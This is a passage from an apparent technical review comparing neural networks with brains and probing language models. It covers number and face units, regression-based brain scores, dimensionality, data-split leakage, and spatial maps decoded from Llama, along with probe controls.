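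Requiring that stimulus set have no effect should exclude such units, but only if the test can detect the effect. Suppose a unit's average response to one set is higher than to the other two by a fifth of the standard deviation of its responses to similar pictures. The test would miss this difference about 87% of the time with 336 pictures, and about 1% of the time with ten times as many. A stricter significance threshold would make a real effect of stimulus set even easier to miss.

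Some researchers measure the confounds instead of trying to hold them constant. In *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020) gave networks and people the same comparison task, using pictures designed so they could measure how much features other than number contributed to the answers.

Nasr and colleagues also tested whether the selected units' responses could be used to judge if two pictures contained the same number of dots. They trained a small network with 16 intermediate units to make this judgement from the responses. It was right 81% of the time on new pictures, compared with 50% by chance. It made more mistakes when the numbers were close together or large, as people and monkeys do. When it was wrong, the selected units' response to their preferred number was 91% of its level on correct trials. These results show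 that the selected units carry information about number. But Nasr and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen or unselected units, so we can't tell whether the selected units carry more of this information than the rest of the layer.

The tuning curves had another brain-like property. They were roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale, as are those of number neurons in monkeys. This is less distinctive than it seems, because a unit can get such a curve by combining two inputs that simply rise with number and level off. If one input levels off early and excites the unit, while the other levels off late and inhibits it, the response might be

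$$g(n)=\frac{n}{n+2}-\frac{n}{n+20}=\frac{18}{n+22+40/n}.$$

The result is the same for $n$ and $40/n$, so the curve is exactly symmetric on a logarithmic scale and peaks at $\sqrt{40}\approx 6.3$. The unit would look like a detector for about six dots.

*Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* attributes number-selective units in both trained and untrained networks to weighted sums of rising and falling responses. Nasr and colleagues had reported a silencing experiment as evidence against such an origin, but it does not rule it out. When they silenced "summation units", whose response only rises or only falls with number, the tuned units remained. However, they counted a unit as a summation unit only if it had passed the number test and a straight line explained more than half of the variation in its response. A unit whose response rose with number but also depended on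 dot size would have stayed active. So would one whose response was proportional to $1/n$, because a straight line explains only 46% of its variation across the 16 numbers. About a third of the selected units preferred 1 or 30, the two ends of the range, but few of those counted as summation units.

That account does not require training. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) took AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, and randomly shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer. This destroys the learned filters but keeps the distribution of weight values that training produced. The team still found units tuned to numbers of dots, using three stimulus sets as controls. Kim and colleagues published the full study in 2021.

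*Visual number sense for real-world scenes* later reported that groups of units in AlexNet represented the number of objects in real scenes only if the network had been trained on pictures. The paper suggests that the network has to separate objects from their background, which is easy with dots on a plain field. Random weights may therefore be enough for number tuning in the simplest displays but not for a general number sense.

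*Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* (Nasr and Nieder, 2021) extended the trained-network result to empty pictures. Some units responded most when there were no dots and less as the number increased, and removing them specifically impaired the network's judgement of zero. This impairment is better evidence than decoding accuracy alone that the units matter to the judgement. But a unit that dots merely suppress would have the same tuning curve, so the curve alone is weak evidence for a concept of zero.

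### Face-selective units in untrained networks

Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, gave AlexNet random weights and looked for units that responded more to faces than to hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. They matched the categories for brightness, contrast, object size and position. They used a rank-sum test at P < 0.001, without correcting for the number of units.

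The last convolutional layer has 43,264 units. Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 of them passed the test for face units, with a standard deviation of 63. About 43 would pass a two-sided test by chance, and only half of those would prefer faces, so chance accounts for roughly a tenth of the face units.

The units also responded more to faces than to other objects in four held-out sets of face pictures, one of them computer-generated. They responded less to both scrambled faces and pictures that kept the texture of a face but not its layout, so local details such as skin or hair texture do not explain their preference. The number of face units changed little when Baek and colleagues varied the spread of the random weights from 5% to 200% of its usual value.

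A simplified calculation shows why random weights can have this effect. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the average activity that faces and other pictures produce in the layer below, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of that activity within a category. A unit with random weights $w$ responds to the two kinds of picture with an average difference of $w\cdot\delta$. Relative to its variation within a category, the typical size of this difference is

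$$\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}}.$$

Half the units will respond at least slightly more to faces than to other pictures, and in a layer of 43,264 units, a few will respond much more. A category should produce more selective units if its pictures resemble one another and differ from all the others.

Baek and colleagues found selective units for 39 of 1,000 categories of photograph. Categories that formed tighter clusters in the network's activity had more selective units, with a correlation of 0.59. In the original set of categories, more units were selective for horns than for faces (772 and 465 in the sample analysed in detail). A researcher who had looked only for face units might have thought faces were special.

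Baek and colleagues describe the strength of face selectivity as comparable to that in monkeys, but the similarity is only approximate. The averages did not differ significantly (P = 0.077), although the distributions did in a second test (P = 0.0002).

Baek and colleagues then trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to detect faces from the units' responses to pictures they had not used for selection. With 465 face units, the classifier did nearly as well as with the whole layer, and much better than with the same number of non-selective units. The comparison with non-selective units was bound to favour the face units, because they had chosen the non-selective units for failing to distinguish any category. A random sample from the layer would have been a fairer baseline. Units selective for other objects supported face detection about as well as face units did, so information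 about faces was spread out, as information about position was in the networks of Luo and colleagues.

Baek and colleagues found that networks trained on photographs that included added faces had fewer face units than untrained networks, but the remaining units were more selective and the classifier detected faces better. Training on photographs without recognisable faces reduced both selectivity and detection. Someone who only counted face units would conclude that experience with faces weakens face coding. The untrained network is a useful baseline here because the researchers also compared tuning strength and task performance.

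Harder tasks separate trained and untrained networks more clearly. In *Challenging the Classical View*, a new readout was trained on an untrained network's features for two views of each face and tested on a third view. Its accuracy was about 16% for expression, which was close to chance, and 6% to 14% for identity, depending on the layer. Telling a face from a chair in matched pictures is therefore a much weaker test of a learned representation than recognising an expression from a new angle.

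## Predicting brain recordings by regression

Counting place units or face units compares a network with the brain one cell type at a time, whereas neural regression needs no cell-type labels. Researchers fit a map from the network's activity to that of each recorded neuron, and treat accurate predictions as evidence that the network resembles that part of the brain. In the entorhinal cortex, networks with few grid-like units predicted the activity of mouse neurons almost as well as recordings from other mice did, which is hard to reconcile with the grid-cell dispute.

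### How a prediction score is made

1. Show the network and the animal the same stimuli. For spatial neurons, locations take the place of stimuli. Put the network's activity in a table $X$, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit, and one neuron's responses in a list $y$.
2. Using only some of the rows, find the weights $\beta$ that minimise $\lVert y - X\beta\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert\beta\rVert^2$. The second term is the ridge penalty, which keeps the weights small. A lasso penalty uses the sum of their absolute values and sets many to zero, and an elastic net combines the two.
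3. Predict the neuron's responses in the remaining rows and correlate the predictions with the real responses.
4. Correct for noise. A neuron responds differently each time it meets the same stimulus, so even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1.

The correction for noise usually relies on repeated trials. In *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, Elmoznino and Bonner (2024) divide the correlation by the reliability of the recordings, called the noise ceiling, and square the result. With a correlation of 0.6 and a ceiling of 0.8, the score is $(0.6/0.8)^2$, or 56% of the variance that a model could explain.

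The fitted weights are a probe that can combine the network's units freely. Three striped firing maps oriented 60 degrees apart add up to a hexagonal one, so the regression could predict a grid cell's firing exactly even if no unit in the network fires in a hexagonal pattern.

### Mouse entorhinal neurons

Nayebi and colleagues used recordings of 620 entorhinal neurons from 12 mice foraging in a box 1 m square. They first measured how well neurons in one mouse can be predicted from neurons in other mice, to find out how flexible the map needs to be. When they matched each neuron with the single most similar neuron from other mice, the median correlation was 0.52. Ridge regression raised it to 0.84, and the elastic net, which they later used for the models, gave 0.83. Neurons that fit no standard cell type were as predictable as grid cells.

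They then treated each network as if it were another mouse. The networks combined five recurrent designs with four response functions, and learned to output either simulated place cells or x and y coordinates. The results favoured some choices clearly:

- Place-cell targets gave substantially better predictions than coordinates.
- ReLU units did better than linear, tanh or sigmoid units, especially when the network had trained in an arena of a different size.
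- Among ReLU networks, those with gates did better than those without.
- Trained networks did better than untrained ones.

The best network, a UGRNN with ReLU units and place-cell targets, reached about 0.81, close to the 0.83 between mice. The simulated place cells themselves, used as predictors, captured only about half the explainable variance, so the readout target alone does not account for the score. But the target clearly affects the score, as it affects the rate maps.

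The mouse-to-mouse score is not a true upper limit. To predict one mouse, Nayebi and colleagues pooled the neurons of the other 11, because too few source neurons would make the animals look less alike than they are. Pooling gave about 570 noisy predictors on average, while the network supplied 4,096 noiseless ones. Recording more neurons might raise the mouse-to-mouse score further. The box recordings also had no repeated trials, so the scores are not corrected for noise.

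Harder tests lowered the best network's score. It reached 90% of the mouse-to-mouse level after training in a larger arena, and 82% in a comparison with mice running along a virtual track. Giving the network the locations of visual cues on the track raised its score back to about the mouse-to-mouse level. Nayebi and colleagues remain unconvinced that the entorhinal cortex simply is such a network, and they write that matching all their existing data may be too easy a test.

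### Good predictions from networks with few grid cells

Schaeffer and colleagues found it puzzling that networks of this kind predict entorhinal cortex recordings so well. They learn few grid cells and only one module, and their readout targets do not look like real place cells.

The score is a median over all the recorded neurons, and most entorhinal neurons are not grid cells, so a network could predict every grid cell badly and still score high. Nayebi and colleagues found that their network predicted grid cells better than a dedicated grid-cell model did, but the regression can build a grid map by combining units that are not grid-like.

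Schaeffer and colleagues proposed more generally that networks whose activity varies in more independent ways may fit brain recordings better, whether or not they work like the brain, because they give the regression more patterns to combine. The dedicated grid-cell model is an extreme case, because every prediction had to be a mixture of its only nine maps. The best network had 4,096 units, and the regression fitted their weights using 80 of the 400 squares of floor.

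To measure this variety, they used the participation ratio, also called effective dimensionality. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the network's activity along its $i$th principal component, the ratio is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

Four components with variances of 3, 3, 3 and 3 give $144/36 = 4$. Variances of 9, 1, 1 and 1 have the same total but give $144/84 \approx 1.7$, because most of the variation lies along one direction.

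Schaeffer and colleagues trained the same five recurrent designs, with ReLU units and DoS targets, and compared their participation ratios with the published prediction scores. Designs with higher ratios had higher scores. Five designs is a very small sample, and the researchers cautioned that the correlation was not yet strong evidence.

### Why the correlation may not be causal

Higher dimensionality and a closer match to the brain can have the same cause. Training on varied natural images, for example, may increase a network's dimensionality and also teach it features that the brain uses. Dimensionality would then correlate with prediction accuracy even if it contributed nothing to the predictions.

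The participation ratio also depends on how strongly each pattern appears in a network's activity, but a regression can compensate for this by rescaling its weights. In the example with variances of 9, 1, 1 and 1, tripling the activity along the three weak components makes all four variances 9 and raises the ratio from 1.7 to 4. If there are more observations than features, a regression without a penalty divides the corresponding weights by three and makes the same predictions. With a ridge penalty or little data, weak components are harder to use, so the spread of variances can affect the predictions.

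Estimates of the ratio are themselves biased when a researcher has few stimuli or units. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) derives an approximation for this bias. In the simplest case, with $P$ stimuli, $Q$ units and a true ratio of $\gamma$, the average reciprocal of the estimate is

$$\frac1\gamma + \frac1P + \frac1Q .$$

With 165 stimuli and very many units, a true ratio of 100 would be measured as about 62, while a true ratio of 5 would be measured almost correctly. Experiments with few stimuli therefore make high-dimensional networks look more alike than they are.

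### Tests in vision and hearing

The best evidence for the conjecture comes from vision. Elmoznino and Bonner measured the effective dimensionality of 568 layers from 46 image networks. They then used the layers to predict how 168 recording sites in the macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex, an area important for recognising objects, responded to 3,200 images. Layers with higher effective dimensionality predicted the recordings better, even among layers at the same position in the same architecture, which have equal numbers of units. The relationship also held separately for untrained, supervised and self-supervised networks, and in human brain scans, but it did not appear in the monkeys' primary visual cortex (V1).

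These comparisons rule out depth, layer size and training as complete explanations. Elmoznino and Bonner interpret the result more favourably than Schaeffer and colleagues do. They consider high dimensionality a useful property of visual networks, and it also helped their networks learn new object categories. But they say their method cannot measure the dimensionality of the visual cortex. In their simulations, a high-dimensional model predicts the brain better even if the brain's code is low-dimensional.

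Other studies of vision found a weaker link or none. In *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019), the number of features in a layer was moderately correlated with scores for the visual area V4 (r = 0.46) but not with scores for IT. Conwell and colleagues later found no correlation between effective dimensionality and prediction across a varied set of trained networks. Elmoznino and Bonner replied that this measure means different things in different architectures, and that Conwell and colleagues had calculated it differently than they had.

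Whether a layer's dimensionality correlates with how well it predicts neurons depends heavily on the calculation. In *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023) tested 516 layers from 32 networks and found no strong correlation when they used all of each layer's activity. They found a relatively strong correlation in IT when they averaged each feature over all positions in the image, as Elmoznino and Bonner had done to calculate dimensionality. But the averaging generally made the predictions worse, so it had discarded information that helps predict neurons.

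Canatar and colleagues also explain why the participation ratio should not be enough. For ridge regression, they write the prediction error as

$$E = \sum_i W_i E_i ,$$

where $W_i$ is the share of the neural variance that lies along the network's $i$th component. $E_i$ is the fraction of that share still unexplained after fitting, and depends on the network's variances and the amount of training data. Suppose $E_i$ is 0.05, 0.4 and 0.9 for a strong, a medium and a weak component. If the neural variance divides among them as 80%, 15% and 5%, the error is about 0.15. If it divides as 5%, 15% and 80%, the error is 0.78. The participation ratio is the same in both cases.

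They used this formula to find out what training changes. They combined the variances of a trained ResNet-50 with the alignment terms $W_i$ of an untrained one, and vice versa. Using the trained network's alignment terms improved predictions of IT with either set of variances, so the trained network's advantage did not come merely from having more dimensions. But early layers predicted V1 better than late ones mainly because of their variances.

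In hearing, effective dimensionality correlates only modestly with prediction scores. Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, used 19 audio networks to predict brain scans of 28 people listening to 165 short natural sounds. Effective dimensionality accounted for 19% of the variation in prediction scores in one dataset and 20% in the other. Schaeffer and colleagues cite an earlier version of this work as finding the same relationship as in vision and the entorhinal cortex, but effective dimensionality left about four-fifths of the variation unexplained.

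Tuckute and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis, which involves no fitted weights. It measures how much the network's responses to each pair of sounds differ, does the same for the brain's responses, and correlates the two sets of differences. Dimensionality accounted for a similar 15% and 18% of the variation in these scores. They argue that this helps rule out the link between dimensionality and the scores being a side effect of regression, because representational similarity analysis uses every dimension and cannot pick out the few that happen to fit.

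The conjecture is therefore partly right. A network with too few dimensions cannot predict a varied population of neurons, and among similar image networks, the number of dimensions is informative about how well they predict neurons. But dimensionality does not explain most of the differences between audio networks, or why training helps in IT. Nobody has reported using the mouse recordings to measure alignment and dimensionality separately for the entorhinal networks, which would be the equivalent test.

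### Language models and neighbouring samples

Researchers also use language models to predict the brain activity of people who are reading or listening. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022) found that training consistently improved these predictions in three kinds of network, but that a model's skill at predicting text was a poor indicator of how well it predicted brain activity. Untrained models did better than many researchers expected, partly because of how studies divided their data.

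Brain scans change slowly, so measurements taken close together are similar. If adjacent measurements had a correlation of 0.8, copying the previous measurement would give a score of 0.8 without using the text. When a random fifth of the measurements is held out, about 96% of them have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data. A language model's activity also changes gradually within a passage, so a regression can learn the typical brain response to each passage and fill in the missing measurements. A contiguous split, which holds out whole stretches of data, removes most of these neighbours from the training data.

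*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) compared shuffled and contiguous train-test splits. With shuffled splits, a feature that encoded only closeness in time predicted the recordings better than the language models did, and accounted for most of the neural variance the models explained. With contiguous splits, untrained models explained no neural variance beyond what sentence length and a sentence's position in its passage explained. On one dataset, these two features and fixed word embeddings, which represent each word the same way in every context, accounted for most of the trained models' scores. Word senses and sentence structure added a small amount.

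In *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains* (2025), Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues extended the tests to more models, methods and recordings. Position and word rate (the number of words per unit of time) predicted the recordings about as well as trained language models and fully accounted for the scores of untrained ones. They also found that the way researchers extract a model's activity can favour some classes of model over others.

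When two sets of features predict the same variance, either may still be relevant. Suppose simple features explain 20% of the variance, a language model explains 22%, and both together explain 25%. The model adds 5 percentage points, and the other 17 of its 22 are shared with the simple features. Position could account for the shared part, but so could something that varies with it, such as a reader's growing understanding of the passage. Fixed word embeddings also contain a lot of information about meaning. If they account for a model's score, that result weakens the claim that the brain and the model use context in similar ways, but not the claim that both represent words.

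The mouse regressions have a spatial version of the same problem. Nayebi and colleagues chose the training squares at random from across the floor, so a test square away from the walls had an 83% chance of touching at least one training square. They had also smoothed the neurons' maps, which spreads the noise in one square into its neighbours. If the noise was independent between squares before smoothing, its correlation between adjacent squares would be about 0.78 afterwards. This also raised the mouse-to-mouse scores, so the ranking of the networks may still be right, but holding out a whole region of the floor would be a much better test.

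### Replies in defence of brain scores

A reviewer in *Open reviews* (2025) accepted that shuffled splits had undermined two core results of an influential 2021 paper by Schrimpf and colleagues, but said the problem belonged to "a particular thread of papers". Hadidi and colleagues agree that many studies in the field avoid these pitfalls. The criticism is decisive for the affected results but does not refute neural regression in general.

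Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, offers a more direct defence. The correlations between language models and brain scans persisted when Parra reduced the number of dimensions and used other similarity measures. Parra also tested three models trained to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, much as the language models had been trained to do with text. The protein models scored at most 0.03, while the weakest text-trained model scored 0.23.

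The protein-model control is good evidence that training on language matters. It also suggests that position and length contributed little to these scores, because a protein model's activity should reflect them too. But the control can't show which part of language is responsible, since a protein model has learned neither word meanings nor sentence structure.

Two studies from 2026 changed brain alignment directly and reached different conclusions. One of them, *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, removed brain alignment from language models and compared them with matched models that had kept it. The altered models did worse on a large collection of language tasks, so the features that predict brain activity overlap with those a model needs for language. That overlap could consist mostly of word meanings, so the result does not show that the brain and the model process sentences in the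 same way.

Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, instead trained a language model to become more similar to brain scans. Its similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.34, out of a maximum of 0.54 set by the reliability of the scans. But training on targets that no longer corresponded to the brain still raised similarity to 0.31, so about seven-eighths of the gain did not require the correct brain data. Rahbar detected no improvement in the model's handling of syntax.

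The size of this false gain is partly predictable. Rahbar found that a shuffled target scores about $k/n$ against the real one, where $k$ is the number of independent dimensions in the target and $n$ is the number of sentences. With 50 dimensions, this baseline is 0.1 for 500 sentences and 0.5 for 100. A researcher can calculate the baseline before training anything, and a score of 0.34 is hard to interpret without it.

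### Comparisons that allow less freedom

One way to limit the regression is to run it in both directions. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) predicts neurons from model units and then model units from neurons, and combines the two scores as

$$\frac{2R_{\text{fwd}}R_{\text{rev}}}{R_{\text{fwd}}+R_{\text{rev}}}.$$

A network that contains the brain's features among many unrelated ones might score 0.6 when it predicts the recordings and 0.1 when the recordings predict its features. The harmonic mean of these scores is 0.17, compared with an ordinary average of 0.35, so the combined score penalises a network for its unrelated features. But the reverse score can also be low because the experimenters recorded too few neurons, so it should be compared with the score between animals with similar numbers of recorded cells.

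A single score doesn't show which dimensions of a model's activity drive the predictions, so researchers can also examine the fitted regression. *Back to the Feature* does this for a language model whose activity is used to predict electrical recordings from people listening to a story.

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) tests whether a model that matches one brain region also reproduces that region's pattern of similarity to other regions. A layer that matches IT, for instance, should resemble V4 and V1 about as much as IT does. Models with nearly equal scores on the ordinary test differed sharply on this one, and even top-ranked models often failed it. The paper argues that a model can be useful as a tool without being a good account of how the visual cortex computes.

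A measure can be too strict. One-to-one matching would reject most of the entorhinal networks, but it gave a correlation of only 0.52 between mice, which presumably use the same kind of code. Nayebi and colleagues therefore look for the least flexible map that still predicts one animal's recordings from another's. The test based on patterns across regions meets a similar standard. Those patterns are highly stable from one person's brain to the next, so a model's failure is unlikely to mean that the test is too strict for real brains to pass.

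## Maps of the world read out of language models

The same kind of regression that predicts brain scans from a language model's activity can also predict facts about the world. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used it to predict the latitudes and longitudes of named places. The predictions formed a recognisable map of the world, although the models had learned only from text. They concluded that language models have some of the basic ingredients of a world model.

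### Coordinates from place names

Gurnee and Tegmark studied the Llama-2 models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and the smaller Pythia models. They gave each model one name at a time and recorded every layer's activity at the name's last token (a word or part of a word). They then fitted ridge regressions to predict coordinates from this activity for three datasets of places, and dates for three other datasets. They fitted each regression on some of the names and tested it on the others.

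The table gives $R^2$ for Llama-2-70B, measured 60% of the way through its layers. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe predicts no better than always guessing the average. The nonlinear probe was a small network with 256 hidden units.

| Dataset | Items | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
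| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and it was higher for larger models. Prompting the model with a question about a place's location barely changed accuracy, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered it considerably.

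The probes' accurate predictions for new places show that Llama's activity contains information about location. The similar scores of the two probes suggest that this information is also easy to read, because a weighted sum is enough to extract it. Information can be present without being easy to read. For instance, if two units are each +1 or −1 at random, no weighted sum of them reveals whether they agree, but their product is +1 exactly when they do. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that an accurate probe does not imply that Llama uses the information to produce text.

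### Countries or coordinates

Gurnee and Tegmark also point out that the map's geometry could come from the probe. Suppose Llama's activity indicated only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. The regression could learn from its training data that France is at about 47° north and 2° east, and predict those coordinates for every place in France. The predictions would look like a map even if nothing in Llama's activity indicated that France is next to Spain.

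Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, calculated that guessing each place's position as the average for its true country gives an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Both are higher than Llama-2-70B's 0.911.

To test this explanation, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when fitting the probe. For each place, they measured the proportion of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own predicted position was. For Llama-2-70B, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real spatial code, because features for larger regions could also produce this result. If Llama's activity for Togo and Ghana shares a "West Africa" feature, a probe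 fitted to Ghana's location will put Togo nearby.

Barenholtz made the test harder by leaving whole continents out of the probe's training data. For Llama-2-7B, $R^2$ fell to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than guessing the average. A missing country usually has neighbours in the training data, but most places on a missing continent do not. Together, the two results suggest that the probe can predict locations within regions covered by its training data but has not learned a coordinate system that covers the globe.

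### Space neurons and brain cells

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for evidence that the model uses the information the probe decodes by searching for single neurons whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. The best matches, which they call space neurons and time neurons, were sensitive to where or when something was. Because they picked these neurons from a very large number of candidates, chance alone would produce some correlation, and they don't report how much.

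Gurnee and Tegmark tested a time neuron by fixing its activity at different values while Llama-2-7B completed a sentence about when a famous song, film or book was written. Changing the value changed the predicted decade in all three cases. They also fixed nine other neurons in the same layer for comparison.

The test of the space neurons was weaker. Gurnee and Tegmark set each of two neurons to zero and listed the ten places in a sample of Wikipedia where this most worsened the prediction of the next word. For one neuron, most of these were climate classifications and temperatures, and in the worst case the probability of the correct token fell to about an eighth of its previous value. For the other, the next word was usually "Europe". These lists suggest that the neurons contribute to geographical text, but the same test would give ten places for any neuron, and the paper does not report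 the results for randomly chosen neurons. In addition, a neuron that helps to produce the word "Europe" might represent a region rather than a coordinate.

Gurnee and Tegmark do not compare these units with brain cells, and mention place cells and grid cells only once, at the end, as possible inspiration for later work. Any resemblance would be loose. A neuron that tracks latitude responds about equally to Oslo and Anchorage, whereas a place cell fires at only one or two spots when the animal is in a small box. Place cells also indicate where the animal is now, while Llama's activity reflects facts about a place that someone has named. Martorell (2025), in *From Text to Space*, does draw an analogy with the hippocampus, suggesting that language models might develop specialised spatial representations as well. The analogy is a reason to look for such units in a model, but it does not show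 that the model has them.

### The same map from word statistics

Places near each other tend to appear in similar texts, so a probe might get coordinates from word associations alone. Barenholtz tested this with static word embeddings, a kind of fixed representation also used as a baseline for brain scores. Each word's embedding depends only on which words tend to occur near it, and no network processes the place name. Barenholtz used the same places, train-test split and kind of regression as Gurnee and Tegmark.

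Averaging the embeddings of the words in a name gives the same vector to places that share a name, so Barenholtz also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate fixed vector for each Wikipedia article. The table compares the methods on 5,984 places.

| Source of the prediction | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Median error | Correlation within countries (latitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word embeddings | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 |
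| Wikipedia2Vec, words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.13 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, articles | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 |

Some clues are easy to recognise. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and those of western places to the names of American universities.

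Barenholtz describes the article vectors as matching Pythia-2.8B on coordinates. This is true of $R^2$, but Pythia's median error was half that of the article vectors. $R^2$ depends on squared errors, so a few very bad predictions can lower it sharply even when most predictions are good. For example, errors of 1, 1, 1 and 9 have the same mean square as four errors of about 4.6. For a claim about maps, the median error is at least as relevant as $R^2$.

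Llama's activity also contains more than country labels. When Barenholtz removed what a linear map could predict from a place's country, $R^2$ fell to about zero, but a new probe could still order places within a country. The correlation for latitude was 0.55, higher than before, probably because differences between countries no longer dominated the fit. Also removing what the static embeddings could predict lowered the correlation only to 0.46. Word associations therefore account for much of the coarse map but less of the finer detail.

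Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why coordinates should be easy to decode from word embeddings. Suppose that how often two place names occur together, after correcting for how common each name is, depends only on the distance between the places:

$$M_{ij} = C(\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert).$$

This has the same form as the similarity matrix $\Sigma$ in the theory of centre-surround targets, and its components are again waves. Word embeddings learn the strongest ones. If co-occurrence falls off smoothly with distance, these are the longest waves, which are nearly straight slopes across the region. For positions $x$ spread evenly from −1 to 1, a single half-wave, $\sin(\pi x/2)$, predicts $x$ with

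$$R^2 = \frac{96}{\pi^4} \approx 0.986.$$

A linear probe can therefore recover a position from very few components, and adding shorter waves makes the estimate more precise. Karkada and colleagues found this slow variation across the map in the embeddings of 48 US states and in a language model's activity for those states.

They also suggest a similar argument might apply to grid cells. But statistics that favour the longest waves resemble the plain Gaussian targets that produced no hexagons in Schaeffer and colleagues' networks, so something else would have to select the shorter wavelengths of a lattice.

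The static baseline serves the same purpose as the untrained networks from which Luo and colleagues decoded an animal's location. Its success shows that a fairly accurate map can be read out even when no network has processed the name in context. Llama could still have built a map from the same associations, and the information is still geographical, since the associations exist partly because of where places are. The article vectors also had an advantage over Llama because each already belonged to the right place, whereas Llama had to identify the place from its name.

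### Random labels as a control

Static embeddings test what a probe can extract without the language model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much a probe can learn by memorising. They worked with ELMo, an early language model built from LSTMs, and trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag, which it kept in every sentence. "Dog" might always count as a verb, for example. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising individual words and memorising their tags. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as

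$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}.$$

They did the same for a harder grammatical task, finding the word that each word depends on. The simplest probe for that task was bilinear, meaning that it multiplies the activities for two words by each other and by fitted weights.

| Task and probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
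| Part of speech, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Dependency, bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Dependency, one hidden layer | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |
| Dependency, two hidden layers | 93.9% | 92.0% | 1.9 |

On the dependency task, the probe with two hidden layers was the most accurate, but the bilinear probe was the most selective. On part-of-speech tagging, the linear and nonlinear probes were almost equally accurate, but the linear one was much more selective. The linear probe still got 71% of the random labels right, so a linear probe can memorise a great deal.

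The control also reversed the ranking of ELMo's layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise their tags.

A highly selective probe can still be the wrong choice. The nonlinear probes may have been better at finding dependencies because the bilinear probe cannot read some of the information about sentence structure. Accuracy on random labels also depends partly on the model, since a probe can memorise the labels only if the model's activity identifies the words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) rejects the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Its prompting method scored 74.48% on the control, which would have made it the least selective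 probe, although another of the paper's tests had indicated the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly a probe can describe the labels, and reports that this avoids tuning the probe for selectivity.

The random-label control would need changing for place names, because each place is in only the training set or the test set, whereas words recur in both. If every place had random coordinates, no probe could predict those of a new place, so the control would score about zero however much the probe could memorise. Moving whole countries to random positions would be more informative. If a probe fitted this scrambled world as well as the real one, it would be learning the positions of countries from its training labels.

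*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control in a similar way. Its probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Because success depends on the state's position in the chain, one control gives every state at a position the same random label. All 50 main probes did better than a second control, which shuffles the real labels among states at the same position.

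### Deleting the direction that a probe finds

These controls cannot show whether a model uses the information a probe decodes. Researchers often test this by deleting the probe's direction from the model's activity and measuring performance. If performance barely changes, they may conclude that the model did not need the information.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested whether deleting the probe's direction had removed the information. In the main experiments, small transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models (a newer kind of sequence model) learned to track whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, the result of successive permutations, or how deeply brackets were nested. After the deletion, Jiang fitted a new probe to the same layer. In 58 of 60 trained networks, its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. The information was still there in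 other directions, just as unit B still carried the signal after unit A was removed in the earlier two-unit example.

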